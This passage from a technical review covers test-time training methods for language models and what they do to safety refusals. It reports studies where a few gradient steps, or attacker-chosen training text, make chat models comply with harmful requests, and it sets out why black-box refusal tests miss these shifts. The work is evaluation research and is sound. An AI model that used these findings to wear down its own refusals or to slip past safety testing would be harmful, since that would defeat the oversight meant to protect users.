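where $s$ runs over all the tokens in completed chunks. An old token affects a new one in proportion to the overlap between their activations, and a token from the first chunk counts as much as one from the latest. After 128K tokens in chunks of 1,024, the model has made 128 writes, all still at full strength. It loses them only at the end of the document, when $D$ returns to its starting value.

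Feng and colleagues capped the size of each write when they evaluated Qwen3-4B, to keep the accumulated change under control. The cap does not limit the total change, which can reach 128 times the cap after 128 writes in the same direction. Writes in different directions would partly cancel.

The model has to learn to use these updates, so Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with them on about 35 billion more tokens. They gave a copy the same training without updates. On RULER, a synthetic benchmark of finding and combining facts in long texts, the version with updates scored 78.7% at 64K tokens, compared with 74.3% for the copy, and 77.0% compared with 74.8% at 128K. At 4K it was slightly worse, at 96.1% compared with 96.6%. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B-Base gained 2.1 and 2.7 points at 64K.

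### TTT-NTP: one write per prompt

TTT-NTP, the method that Ouyang and colleagues proposed, changes the same down projections but makes a single write before it answers. The target for each token is the same layer's hidden state at the next position, passed through a trained matrix. The model reads the prompt, collects the activations as columns of $X$ and the targets as columns of $Y$, and solves for the change that best maps one to the other:

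$$\Delta D = (Y - DX)\,X^{\top}(XX^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

Here $Y - DX$ is the error of the current matrix and $\lambda$ penalises large changes. On long prompts, the calculation uses only the last 8,192 tokens. The model adds a scaled $\Delta D$ to $D$, generates its answer and then restores the original matrix. It does not reprocess the prompt after the update, so it answers using the updated weights and a cache computed with the old ones.

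Ouyang and colleagues tried this on four base models after further training on 0.1 to 2 billion tokens. They also gave the models the same training without updates, and with their own version of In-Place TTT. The table gives average RULER accuracy over lengths from 4K to 32K:

| Model | As released | Further training, no updates | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8% | 49.9% | 51.8% | 59.7% |
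| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 70.6% | 62.9% | 62.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 71.4% |

In-Place TTT falls below the released model in every row. On the three larger models, most of the drop appears even without updates, so the further training probably caused it. This does not necessarily contradict the results of Feng and colleagues, who compared two copies with equal training rather than a trained copy with the released model. They also trained on at least ten times as much text.

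### One checkpoint, several sets of effective weights

With any of these methods, a checkpoint's name no longer determines which weights compute an answer. An operator can run the same checkpoint with updates off, with In-Place TTT or with another update rule, and the developer's published safety results for the ordinary model apply only when updates are off. The choice of rule can matter a lot. When Ouyang and colleagues removed the inverse matrix from the formula for $\Delta D$ but kept the same trained Llama model and prompts, average RULER accuracy fell from 59.7% to 12.6%.

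The further training also changes $W_0$, as it does when a transformer is converted to TTT-E2E, so a safety-tested chat model would need new refusal tests with updates both off and on. Neither group's main experiments measured refusals, and most of their models were base models, which have not had the usual training to refuse. Ouyang and colleagues recommend broader evaluation, including tests of factuality and robustness, before anyone uses the method where errors have serious consequences.

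A standard refusal probe also reaches different states in different designs:

| Design | When it updates | What becomes of an old write | Updates in an 800-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | every token | shrinks with each token | 800 |
| In-Place TTT, 1,024-token chunks | every full chunk | stays until the document ends | 0 |
| TTT-NTP | once, after the prompt | disappears after the answer | 1 |

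Short probes would therefore not test any of In-Place TTT's updates. They would test TTT-NTP's update, but it would be fitted to a few hundred tokens at most. When a user puts the same request at the end of a long document, TTT-NTP's update is fitted mainly to the document.

### Gated DeltaNet and where the likeness to training ends

Some released models already have fast weights in a formal sense. Gated DeltaNet adds a forgetting gate to the delta rule:

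$$M_{\text{new}} = aM + \beta\,(v - aMk)\,k^{\top}$$

Here $a$ is the share of the old memory the model keeps and $\beta$ is the step size. With $a = 1$, this is DeltaNet's update. The gradient of $\tfrac12\lVert Mk - v\rVert^2$ is $(Mk - v)k^{\top}$, so the correction is one gradient step on a one-matrix network, taken after the old memory is scaled by $a$.

The retention arithmetic for Titans applies here with $a = 1-\alpha$. According to *FG$^2$-GDN* (2026), DeltaNet without a gate retains past associations indefinitely, and they can interfere with one another in long texts. The gate reduces this interference, but it fades the whole memory, not just what is out of date (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). Kimi Delta Attention, a later variant, gives each feature dimension its own forgetting rate. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) reports that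 some inputs can erase earlier information from recurrent state, though attention layers may recover part of it.

Like Qwen3-Next, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 series use Gated DeltaNet, as Saka (2026) notes in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* Unlike In-Place TTT added to a model later, this memory is part of the architecture, so it was running throughout training and in every safety test. Even short tests of these models therefore include the update mechanism, though not long inputs.

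These layers formally learn by gradient descent, but they behave differently from a model in ordinary training. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) reversed the sign of the updates in LaCT, a key-value design with a small MLP as its memory, so that each step made the memory worse at returning the right values. When they retrained the model from scratch with this rule, its perplexity was 16.19, slightly better than the normal version's 16.43. When they gave a trained model more steps per update without retraining it, the memory fitted its key-value pairs better but the model performed worse.

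Liu and colleagues show that the updates in such layers amount to linear attention, a weighted sum over past tokens, and that the rest of the network can learn to use that sum whichever sign it has. They conclude that the layers do not memorise key-value pairs and look them up. Evidence that fine-tuning on some text weakens refusals therefore may not apply to a key-value memory that reads the same text. Their analysis does not cover TTT-E2E, which trains on the next-token loss itself.

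### Gradient steps on unmodified open models

Saka tested released models that took gradient steps without any preparation. After every 128 tokens, the model took one step on its next-token loss, changing only the down projections in the last quarter of its blocks. Attention covered the latest 2K tokens, and the weights reset for each document. The update rule had no forgetting term, so about 250 steps accumulated over a 32K-token book.

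On 20 books, the frozen Qwen3-1.7B had a loss of 3.093 nats with a 2K window and 3.091 with the full 32K context. With a 2K window and updates, the loss was 2.922, so the updated model typically gave the right next token about 18% more probability than the frozen model did with the full context. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the updates, because this small model gained almost nothing from the extra 30K tokens of context.

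The updates did not help the models recall facts. Qwen3-4B answered 84% of RULER questions correctly with a full 4K-token text in its context window. It answered 32% correctly with only the last 2K tokens in the window, and 31% when it had also updated its weights on the full text. Saka concludes that the weights had picked up the document's style and vocabulary. The model would presumably also lose an instruction that had left the window, as with TTT-E2E.

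Ordinary transformers reduced their loss by 5–8% in this way, and models with Gated DeltaNet by less than 1%. Saka attributes the difference to the Gated DeltaNet layers already adapting to the document, but that may be only part of the reason. The gradient steps carried information forward from earlier in the book, while the recurrent memory apparently did not, because Saka recomputed each 2K window from scratch. The models also come from separate releases and may differ in more than their attention layers.

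Saka also used the same kind of step to store facts deliberately, which required far heavier training than reading does. After 20 passes over each of 30 facts, the writable weights of Qwen3-4B had moved by only 0.48% of their size, but its score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, had fallen from 86.5% to 48.5%. About 24 points of the drop came from answers that lacked the required marker, and the other 14 from worse reasoning. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed (71.5% before and 72.2% after), so an operator who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage. Saka did not test refusals.

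## Refusals after a model is trained on one prompt

A few gradient steps on a user's request can make a safety-trained model fulfil harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, although the effect varies greatly between models and settings. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski measured this in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (May 2026), using released chat models that had learned to refuse but had no preparation for test-time updates. The model keeps the changed weights for only one request.

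### Fifty requests, ten answers each

Each trial starts with one of 50 harmful requests from the existing AdvBench collection. The model takes 1, 2, 5 or 10 gradient steps on the next-token loss of the request itself, then reads the request again and writes ten answers of up to 512 tokens. Another model, Llama3 70B, judges whether each answer is safe. The context is the same with and without the update, so any difference in refusals comes from the change in weights or from chance in sampling the answers.

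Antonelli and colleagues tested seven open-weight models this way with LoRA adapters. They also ran a version that updates all the weights on the five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives ASR@10 with LoRA:

| Model | No update | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama3 8B | 2% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 2% |
| Llama3 70B | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
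| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 16% | 4% | 14% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Average | 4.0% | 12.9% | 9.7% | 7.4% | 5.7% |

The main published result is that the average rises from 4% to 17%. The 17% is the average of each model's highest result across the four step counts, so it doesn't appear in any column. With the same number of steps for every model, the average reaches at most 12.9%.

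Picking the highest of four noisy results raises the average even when the updates do nothing. If a model's true rate stayed at 4% and it was tested four times on 50 requests, the highest score would average about 7%. So the selection could account for a few of the 13 points, but not most of them.

Each request counts for 2 percentage points, so small changes mean little. Llama3 70B's rise from 4% to 8% is only two extra requests, but Qwen2.5 7B went from 1 request (2%) to 19 (38%). Its 95% interval was below 11% before the update and roughly 26–52% after it, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Llama3 8B went from 1 request to 12 when all its weights were updated, which is the 24% that the paper reports for it.

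ASR@10 also makes the change look larger than it would to a user who asks once. After one step, 17.8% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers were harmful, up from 0.8%. The harmful answers all came from 19 of the 50 requests, and the model complied with those nearly half the time. It still refused the other 31 requests in all ten attempts.

Results were similar on a larger set of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another public collection. One LoRA step raised the average ASR@10 from about 5% to 20%, and the three smaller Qwen models again accounted for nearly all of the rise.

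### More steps, smaller steps

The effect does not grow steadily with the number of steps. However, the table's columns also differ in learning rate (the size of a step), so they do not show the effect of the number of steps alone. For Qwen2.5 7B, the ten-step run used a quarter of the one-step run's learning rate and a quarter of its α, a factor that scales the adapter's output. For Llama3 8B, the one-step run used half the learning rate of the two-step run, which may be why one step had no effect.

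Antonelli and colleagues tuned these settings on a condition with attacker-chosen training text, then used them unchanged for training on the request alone. An operator would tune them to improve useful answers and might end up with smaller or larger updates. The results show that a few steps can weaken refusals, but they don't predict how much refusals would weaken in a product tuned for useful answers.

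JailbreakBench also contains 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. Llama3 8B's refusal rate on these fell from 30% to 10% after two LoRA steps, so it had become more willing to answer in general. Antonelli and colleagues describe this as the general pattern across models, but Qwen2.5 7B does not fit it. After one step, that model fulfilled many more harmful requests, while its refusal rate on harmless ones rose slightly, from 2.4% to 6.8%.

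### Large models and a commercial service

Qwen3 32B never exceeded its starting rate of 2% on AdvBench, and Llama3 70B's rate barely changed. The paper calls the larger models resilient but adds that better settings might change this, since the experimenters adapted theirs from those used for smaller models.

Qwen3 32B looks less secure on a third set, 48 requests about drugs, explosives and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its ASR@10 was 10% without updates and between 21% and 25% at all four step counts. The difference is at most seven requests, so it is only suggestive. Qwen3 8B's ASR@10 changed far more, rising from 19% to 85% after one LoRA step but falling to 0% after five. An evaluator who tried only five or ten steps would have concluded that updating made this model safer.

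Training on the request alone had no measurable effect through Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines. Neither Qwen3 8B nor GPT-OSS 120B gave any harmful answers after five or ten steps. With only 50 requests, however, a true rate of up to about 7% could still produce that result. On the researchers' own machines, Qwen3 8B's rate was also only 2% after five or ten steps, compared with 16% after one step. The paper reports that attacks with fewer than five steps through Tinker failed, but gives no figures. These results are therefore weak evidence that the service protects refusals.

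When an attacker chose the training text, the average ASR@10 rose above 90% on the researchers' machines, and such attacks also succeeded through Tinker.

### Broken answers that the judge called harmful

Repeated training on one short text can damage a model's writing. Across their experiments, Antonelli and colleagues found answers that stopped after a promise to help, kept repeating the same phrase, turned into gibberish or left a template's blanks unfilled. None of these answers would help anyone do harm, but the judge labeled them harmful, apparently because many of them opened with a promise to help.

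To test the judge, they took 300 answers that people had already labelled for JailbreakBench, on which it was right 91% of the time, and added 50 broken outputs from their own runs. It labelled all 50 unsafe, and its accuracy fell to 78%. They then tried several ways to filter out broken text before judging harm:

| Filter | Broken outputs still counted as harmful | Harmful answers missed | Accuracy |
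|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50 | 6 | 78.0% |
| Rules for repetition, echoing and similar faults | 5 of 50 | 6 | 90.9% |
| A language model that checks whether the answer is real | 0 of 50 | 26 | 88.0% |
| The same, told to ignore cut-off endings | 0 of 50 | 6 | 92.3% |

The rules missed five answers that had numbered steps with no content. The language-model check caught those but rejected 20 real harmful answers, because JailbreakBench cuts its texts off at 150 tokens and the check counted the truncation as a fault. Instructing the model to ignore cut-offs fixed this.

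Every attack success rate in the paper counts an answer only if it passes the validity check and the judge labels it unsafe. The rise from 4% to 17% therefore excludes the broken text that the check detected. The judge's accuracy also fell by 13 points, but the match is a coincidence and the two figures are not comparable. The fall in accuracy depends on how many broken answers the researchers added to the benchmark, so it does not measure how often such answers occur after an update.

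The check does not correct the judge's mistakes on well-formed text. In the benchmark, the judge wrongly called 21 ordinary answers harmful, with or without the best filter. ASR@10 magnifies such mistakes because one false alarm in ten answers is enough to count a request as a successful attack. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, a model that always refuses would have an ASR@10 of almost 10%. The low rates without updates suggest that this judge rarely makes mistakes on plain refusals. But an updated model may write vaguer or half-compliant answers that are harder to judge, and the paper reports no human labels for its answers.

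Counting broken answers as safe also hides how many there were. If longer training broke more answers, the attack success rate would fall even though the model had not started refusing again. This may partly explain why some models score lower after five or ten steps. A refusal test after updates should therefore report refusals, harmful answers and broken answers separately.

### The longer record on fine-tuning

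Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a released model further and keeps the result, can weaken refusals even when the new data is harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trace this finding to work from 2024. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat gave more harmful answers after training on general instruction data, and Lyu and colleagues found the same for a Llama 2 model trained on school mathematics.

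In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary instruction examples for five passes (25 gradient steps). Its ASR, measured here with a different set of requests, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Its MMLU score, a measure of general ability, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, the ASR was 2.4% after training on the same 100 examples, but 44.8% after training on 5,000.

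LoRA therefore delayed the loss of refusals but did not prevent it. This seems to conflict with the result for Qwen2.5 7B, where a single LoRA step did harm, but the two experiments scaled their adapters very differently. Antonelli and colleagues multiplied the adapter's output by 64 in that one-step run, whereas the usual formula gives a factor of 2 for the settings that Guo and colleagues report. The same number of LoRA steps can change a model by very different amounts, so an evaluator needs the settings as well as the step count.

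The refusals were also easy to restore. After training on 100 ordinary examples, 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and after training on 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 safety examples were enough. For one version of the model with extra safety training, starting each answer with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests and that fine-tuning disrupts the late layers, which turn this recognition into a refusal.

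Damage in the late layers would matter for TTT-E2E and for Saka's experiments, which both update late MLP layers. It would also make the earlier evidence that refusals depend mostly on middle layers less reassuring. However, some of the evidence that the damage is there is weak. When Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, 96.9% of the preference for refusing returned. But the final activation already contains what every earlier layer contributed, so copying it should restore most of the behaviour wherever the damage is. Their better evidence is that, after fine-tuning, refusals became 11 times more sensitive to changes in part of the last layer's MLP, while answers to science questions became only 1.2 times more sensitive.

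The content of the training text matters too. Fraser and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on its own answers to ordinary questions, and it lost far less safety than when they trained it on human-written answers. This result may not apply to agents that train on their own output, because the original model wrote all the answers before training began. The experiment therefore did not include the feedback loop that caused nearly all the harm in Luo and colleagues' two smaller models.

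Fraser and colleagues also repeated each training run with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. The one-prompt results do not include a measure of variation across seeds, so differences of a few points between settings are not reliable.

Later work proposes ways to preserve refusals during fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) confirms that LoRA training on mathematics problems weakens refusals, though less than training on harmful data, and proposes a method that protects the internal structure behind them. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss as forgetting and adapts methods that help models retain old skills. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, 2026) estimates the safety risk throughout training and restricts the updates accordingly. This preserved refusals in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters without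 much loss of usefulness. An operator might be able to restrict test-time updates in the same way, but these experiments all used ordinary fine-tuning.

### From one request to a long task

A short refusal test can detect the one-prompt effect if the evaluator runs it with updates switched on, because every request triggers its own update. A test of the frozen checkpoint would miss the effect. For this kind of system, evaluators can mostly solve the problem by testing the system as the operator runs it, with the same learning rate and number of steps.

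Antonelli and colleagues reset the weights after each request, and no model took more than ten training steps, all on the same short text. A long TTT-E2E episode involves many more steps, each on new text. Fine-tuning results suggest that small changes can add up, as they did with LoRA between 100 and 5,000 examples, but fine-tuning uses curated examples and passes over them several times.

Even the condition without hostile training data trained the model on a harmful request, because the prompt was that request. It shows what happens when a model learns to predict the words of a question about making a bomb, but it cannot show how training on 50 pages of harmless source code would affect the next refusal. Antonelli and colleagues updated four models on harmless examples while testing a detector for attacks, but they reported only changes in perplexity. Test-time reinforcement learning is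 closer to a long task, because the weight changes persist over hundreds of updates.

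## Refusals over hundreds of updates by majority vote

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model answers each prompt many times, treats its most common answer as correct and changes its weights to give that answer more often. The changes carry over between prompts and can build up over hundreds of updates. In tests on five small models, TTRL strengthened refusals, weakened them or left them almost unchanged, depending largely on the text the models trained on.

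### How agreement becomes a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed the method in *TTRL* for problems without an answer key, mostly in mathematics. The model writes 64 answers to a problem, and a program extracts a short label from each, normally the final number. An answer earns a reward of 1 if its label is the most common one and 0 otherwise.

Among answers to the same prompt, a training algorithm called GRPO then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. The next majority vote uses the updated model's answers. Zuo and colleagues trained on each set of problems between 10 and 80 times, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

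Training on majority-vote rewards can work even when the vote is usually wrong. On AIME, the vote initially picked the right answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that when one of them won the vote, most of the others differed from it and correctly earned 0. Refusals may not be protected in this way, because every refusal earns 0 if a harmful answer wins the vote on a harmful request.

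### Sixty-four votes on one request

Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request with probability 0.6. Suppose also that all refusals count as the same answer and all harmful replies count as one other answer. The probability that refusals get more than half of 64 votes is

$$\sum_{j=33}^{64} \binom{64}{j}\, 0.6^{\,j}\, 0.4^{\,64-j} \approx 0.93$$

So the update makes refusing more likely about 93% of the time. If the model refuses with probability 0.4, the harmful reply wins the vote just as often. A modest initial preference therefore pushes the weights in a fairly consistent direction, and each update makes the next vote more one-sided. If every round doubled the odds of refusing, the probability would rise from 0.6 to 0.75, then 0.86 and then 0.92.

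In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1 if that answer keeps winning the vote and every update makes it more likely. They also trained a model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using a related reward based on the model's confidence. In 22 cases, the training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong.

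More votes help only if the model's most common behaviour is the desired one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by sampling too few votes from errors that occur because the model's most common answer is wrong. With 256 votes, updates to the model in the example would reinforce refusal over 99.9% of the time. But if harmful replies were more common than refusals, extra votes would make the updates more likely to reinforce harmful replies.

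The example depends on all refusals sharing a label. If they were split among many labels, a less common harmful reply with a single label could win the vote. Refusals can also win despite being less common if the harmful replies are split among many labels, which may explain some of the results below.

### Three kinds of training text

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) applied TTRL to five chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Every run included AMC, a set of roughly 80 competition mathematics problems. Runs on AMC alone lasted 250 steps, with eight prompts per step. Mixed runs added about 50 harmful requests or 50 ordinary instructions and lasted 350 steps.

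They measured the ASR on three collections of jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals: JailbreakV-28k, WildJailbreak and Llama Artifacts. The test requests were separate from those used in training. Another model, LlamaGuard3-8B, judged the answers. The table gives the ASR on JailbreakV-28k:

| Model | Before training | Mathematics only | With harmful requests | With ordinary instructions |
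|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% | 24% | 5% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% | 21% | 10% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9% | 7% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% (4% in the last column's run) | 4% | 1% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

**Updates on mathematics alone** changed the ASR little. Across the five models and three collections, 13 of the 15 rates moved by no more than 3 percentage points. The one large change was for Llama 3.2 3B on WildJailbreak, where the ASR fell from 35% to 5%.

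This broadly agrees with Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, who studied models of 7 to 32 billion parameters after ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, with rewards for answers that a program had checked. The models kept or improved their safety scores. Cho and colleagues derive a limit on how far the safe-answer rate for a prompt can move:

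$$|\Delta| \le \frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

Here $s$ is the probability that a given kind of response is safe, and $w$ is a weight that grows with that kind of response's chance of earning the reward. If safety and reward are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the safe-answer rate does not change. It is plausible that they are unrelated for a mathematics problem, but for a harmful request under TTRL, the reward can depend directly on whether the model refuses.

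The derivation also treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them. Training on one kind of prompt can therefore change the answers to another kind, as happened with the ordinary instructions.

Updates on **harmful requests** mostly lowered the attack success rate (ASR). On WildJailbreak, it fell in all five models, for example from 41% to 3% in Qwen2.5 0.5B and from 35% to 16% in Llama 3.2 3B. Results were more varied on Llama Artifacts, a collection written to defeat Llama 3 8B. Qwen2.5 1.5B's ASR rose from 82% to 94%, the only increase in the 15 combinations, and Llama 3 8B's stayed close to 90%.

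The evidence is weak for the rise to 94%, which Khattar and colleagues present as the harmful counterpart of stronger refusals. In an earlier workshop version under the same title, Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) called the effect weak, and their plots show this model's rate moving between about 65% and 90% during training, both with and without harmful requests in the mix. A 12-point difference between the first and last measurements could be mostly noise.

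Ordinary instructions from UltraFeedback, a public collection, raised the ASR in all five models. The rate rose substantially, by 11 to 16 points, in Qwen2.5 0.5B and the two Llama 3.2 models. Qwen2.5 1.5B's 3-point increase is small, given that its rate had already varied between 21% and 25% during training on mathematics alone. Llama 3 8B's rate also rose only slightly, from 1% to 3%.

Khattar and colleagues suggest that the vote rewarded the models for following instructions, which made them more willing to comply in general. But the vote rewards any answer whose label matches the most common one, whether or not the answer follows the instruction, and for open-ended text the label was the last token. The increase in compliance might instead be the general loss of refusals that other researchers have seen after fine-tuning on harmless data. A control run with random rewards could help separate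 the two explanations.

### Why refusals gain more than harmful answers

Khattar and colleagues attribute the uneven results to the labels. Refusals tend to end with the same few phrases, so their last tokens often match. Harmful answers end in many ways, which splits their votes and weakens their combined reward.

This could also explain a result that contradicts the simple majority rule. On Llama Artifacts, Qwen2.5 0.5B initially gave harmful answers 74% of the time, but its ASR was 0% after training on such requests. Out of 64 answers to a typical request, about 17 would be safe and 47 harmful. If the 17 safe answers shared an ending and no harmful ending occurred more than 10 times, the safe answers would win the vote.

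This explanation is incomplete because it would also allow refusals to win for Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose ASR rose. In preliminary runs, Khattar and colleagues gave every answer without a number the same blank label, so refusals and harmful answers without numbers counted as the same answer. Even so, refusals sometimes grew even stronger. One possible reason is that harmful instructions more often contain numbers, such as quantities or numbered steps, and so lose the vote to the blank label. The pattern did not hold for every model and collection.

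There is better evidence that rewards on the harmful requests caused the change. When the experimenters gave rewards only when the winning label was a number, Qwen2.5 0.5B's refusals on JailbreakV-28k no longer became stronger, and the model kept its gains in mathematics. But prompts built to exploit the method can get past this filter and raise the attack success rate.

### Lost accuracy in mathematics

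Adding other prompts reduced what the models gained from training on mathematics. The table shows accuracy on AMC:

| Model | Before training | Mathematics only | With JailbreakV-28k | With WildJailbreak | With Llama Artifacts | With ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 13.0% | 13.3% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 35.0% | 32.3% | 36.0% | 33.7% |
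| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1% | 20.5% | 21.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

When training included harmful requests as well as mathematics, the Llama models ended below their original accuracy in eight of nine runs. The Qwen models still improved, but by less than with mathematics alone. Small differences are unreliable because Khattar and colleagues give Llama 3 8B's accuracy after mathematics-only training as 14.0% in one place and 11.0% in another.

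The mixed training ran longer so that the models would see a comparable amount of mathematics. By the stated proportions, they still saw about an eighth fewer mathematics prompts. This shortfall may account for a little of the loss, but it cannot explain why a model ended up worse than before it was trained.

The loss of accuracy may have another cause. The training logs show that the models had begun to reuse stock phrases whatever the problem. Llama 3.2 1B, for instance, often declared that the answer was 0. Khattar and colleagues link the loss to a trade-off between safety and reasoning, but accuracy also fell with ordinary instructions, when the models refused less, so the loss can occur without stronger refusals.

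Some of the lower ASRs may also reflect such stock phrases rather than refusals. This is a real possibility for Llama 3 8B, which solved no AMC problems after the Llama Artifacts run, and for Llama 3.2 1B, whose ASR on the same collection fell from 18% to 0% while its accuracy dropped to 1.2%. Khattar and colleagues report the ASR but not how often the models refused.

### One drift figure is not enough

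Llama 3.2 3B ended with an attack success rate of 4%, 1% or 20% on JailbreakV-28k, depending on what else it had trained on. An evaluator who added harmful requests would conclude that TTRL made this model safer, while an operator whose users sent mathematics problems and ordinary instructions could see the opposite. Evaluators therefore need to report drift together with the text that produced it, since a single figure is little guide to how the model would behave on other text.

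The model's initial behaviour also matters. The ASR fell or stayed the same in all 12 combinations where the mix included harmful requests and the model initially gave harmful answers less than half the time. In the three where it initially gave them more than half the time, the ASR rose once, barely moved once and fell to zero once, so an evaluator can't predict the direction from the starting rate alone.

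A refusal test can change its own result if updates stay on, because the model then trains on the harmful probes. In these experiments, training on such text usually strengthened refusals on requests the model had not seen, so the evaluator would be measuring a model that the test had made safer. Pausing updates during the test avoids this.

Average rates can also hide changes in opposite directions. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window*, tracked individual mathematics problems during TTRL. They found that 21.6% of problems lost accuracy, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The overall scores hid this because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve. Once a wrong answer won the majority vote, the right one rarely recovered. Refusals might behave similarly, and a request-by-request comparison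 such as RADE's would show it.

Other ways of learning from a model's own output can give different results. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that all the models it tested became less safe after training on data they had generated. Most later variants of TTRL still rely on how often each answer occurs, according to *MS-TTRL* (2026), so they may also reinforce a model's existing habits.

### How far the results extend

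The five models are small and date from 2024, and larger models may separate harmful requests from ordinary ones more reliably. All the safety figures come from one automatic judge, and some of the starting rates are inconsistent. Before any updates, Llama 3.2 1B had an ASR of 0% on Llama Artifacts in the mathematics-only run and 18% in the mixed run. Differences of a few points are therefore weak evidence.

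These updates also differ from those in a long agent task. Each model went through the same small set of prompts more than 20 times, with 64 attempts at each prompt, whereas an agent usually keeps reading new files and tool results, each only once. Zuo and colleagues left agent tasks and continuously arriving data to future work.

Runs of 250 or 350 steps also don't show where the process ends. When He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model by majority vote on about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose and then collapsed. Even with the most stable settings they found, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps. Training on a small set of problems avoided the collapse, but a service that learned continuously from its users would not have a small, fixed set of prompts.

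## What black-box tests can show about a model before it is updated

A black-box test (one limited to inputs and outputs) cannot guarantee how a model will behave after a later update, no matter how many questions the test includes. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues proved this for a single gradient step on a batch of data in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. A model can pass every black-box test and still fail after that step, but the proof does not show that such models are common.

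### Alignment before and after an update

Bakman and colleagues start from a list $O$ of forbidden pairs. Each pair consists of an input $x$ and an answer $y$ that the model must not give, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and a reply that provides them. A model $f_W$ with weights $W$ is statically aligned if

$$f_W(x) \neq y \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \in O$$

A black-box test can, in principle, check whether a model meets the first definition by trying every input on the list. The second definition, post-update alignment, requires the model to still avoid every forbidden pair after one gradient step on some update data $V$, for every step size $\eta \geq 0$. Since $\eta = 0$ leaves the weights unchanged, a model that meets the second definition also meets the first. According to the theorem, a model that meets the first does not necessarily meet the second, for any non-empty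 $O$ and $V$, even if $V$ is harmless and unrelated to $O$. No black-box test of $f_W$ can establish post-update alignment, even with unlimited questions.

Alignment at every step size is a strict requirement, because a large enough step can ruin any network. However, the proof works for whichever step size the operator uses, so it does not depend on choosing such a large step.

### Same answers, different gradients

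A network with two weights is enough to show the idea. Let $f(x) = w_2 \cdot w_1 \cdot x$. One model has the weights (1, 1), and another has $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. Both multiply their input by 1, so they give identical answers to every question. Now both take a step on the input $x = 1$, with a step size of 0.01 and a loss that rises by 1 for each unit of output. The gradient for each weight is then the value of the other weight:

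| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights $w_1$, $w_2$ before the step | 1, 1 | 10, 0.1 |
| Answer to $x = 1$ before the step | 1 | 1 |
| Change in $w_1$ | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Change in $w_2$ | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| Weights after the step | 0.99, 0.99 | 9.999, 0 |
| Answer to $x = 1$ after the step | 0.98 | 0 |

If 0 is a forbidden answer, the first model is still safe after this step and the second is not. Multiplying out the new weights gives the reason:

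$$w_1^{+} w_2^{+} = w_1 w_2 - \eta\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2) + \eta^2 w_1 w_2$$

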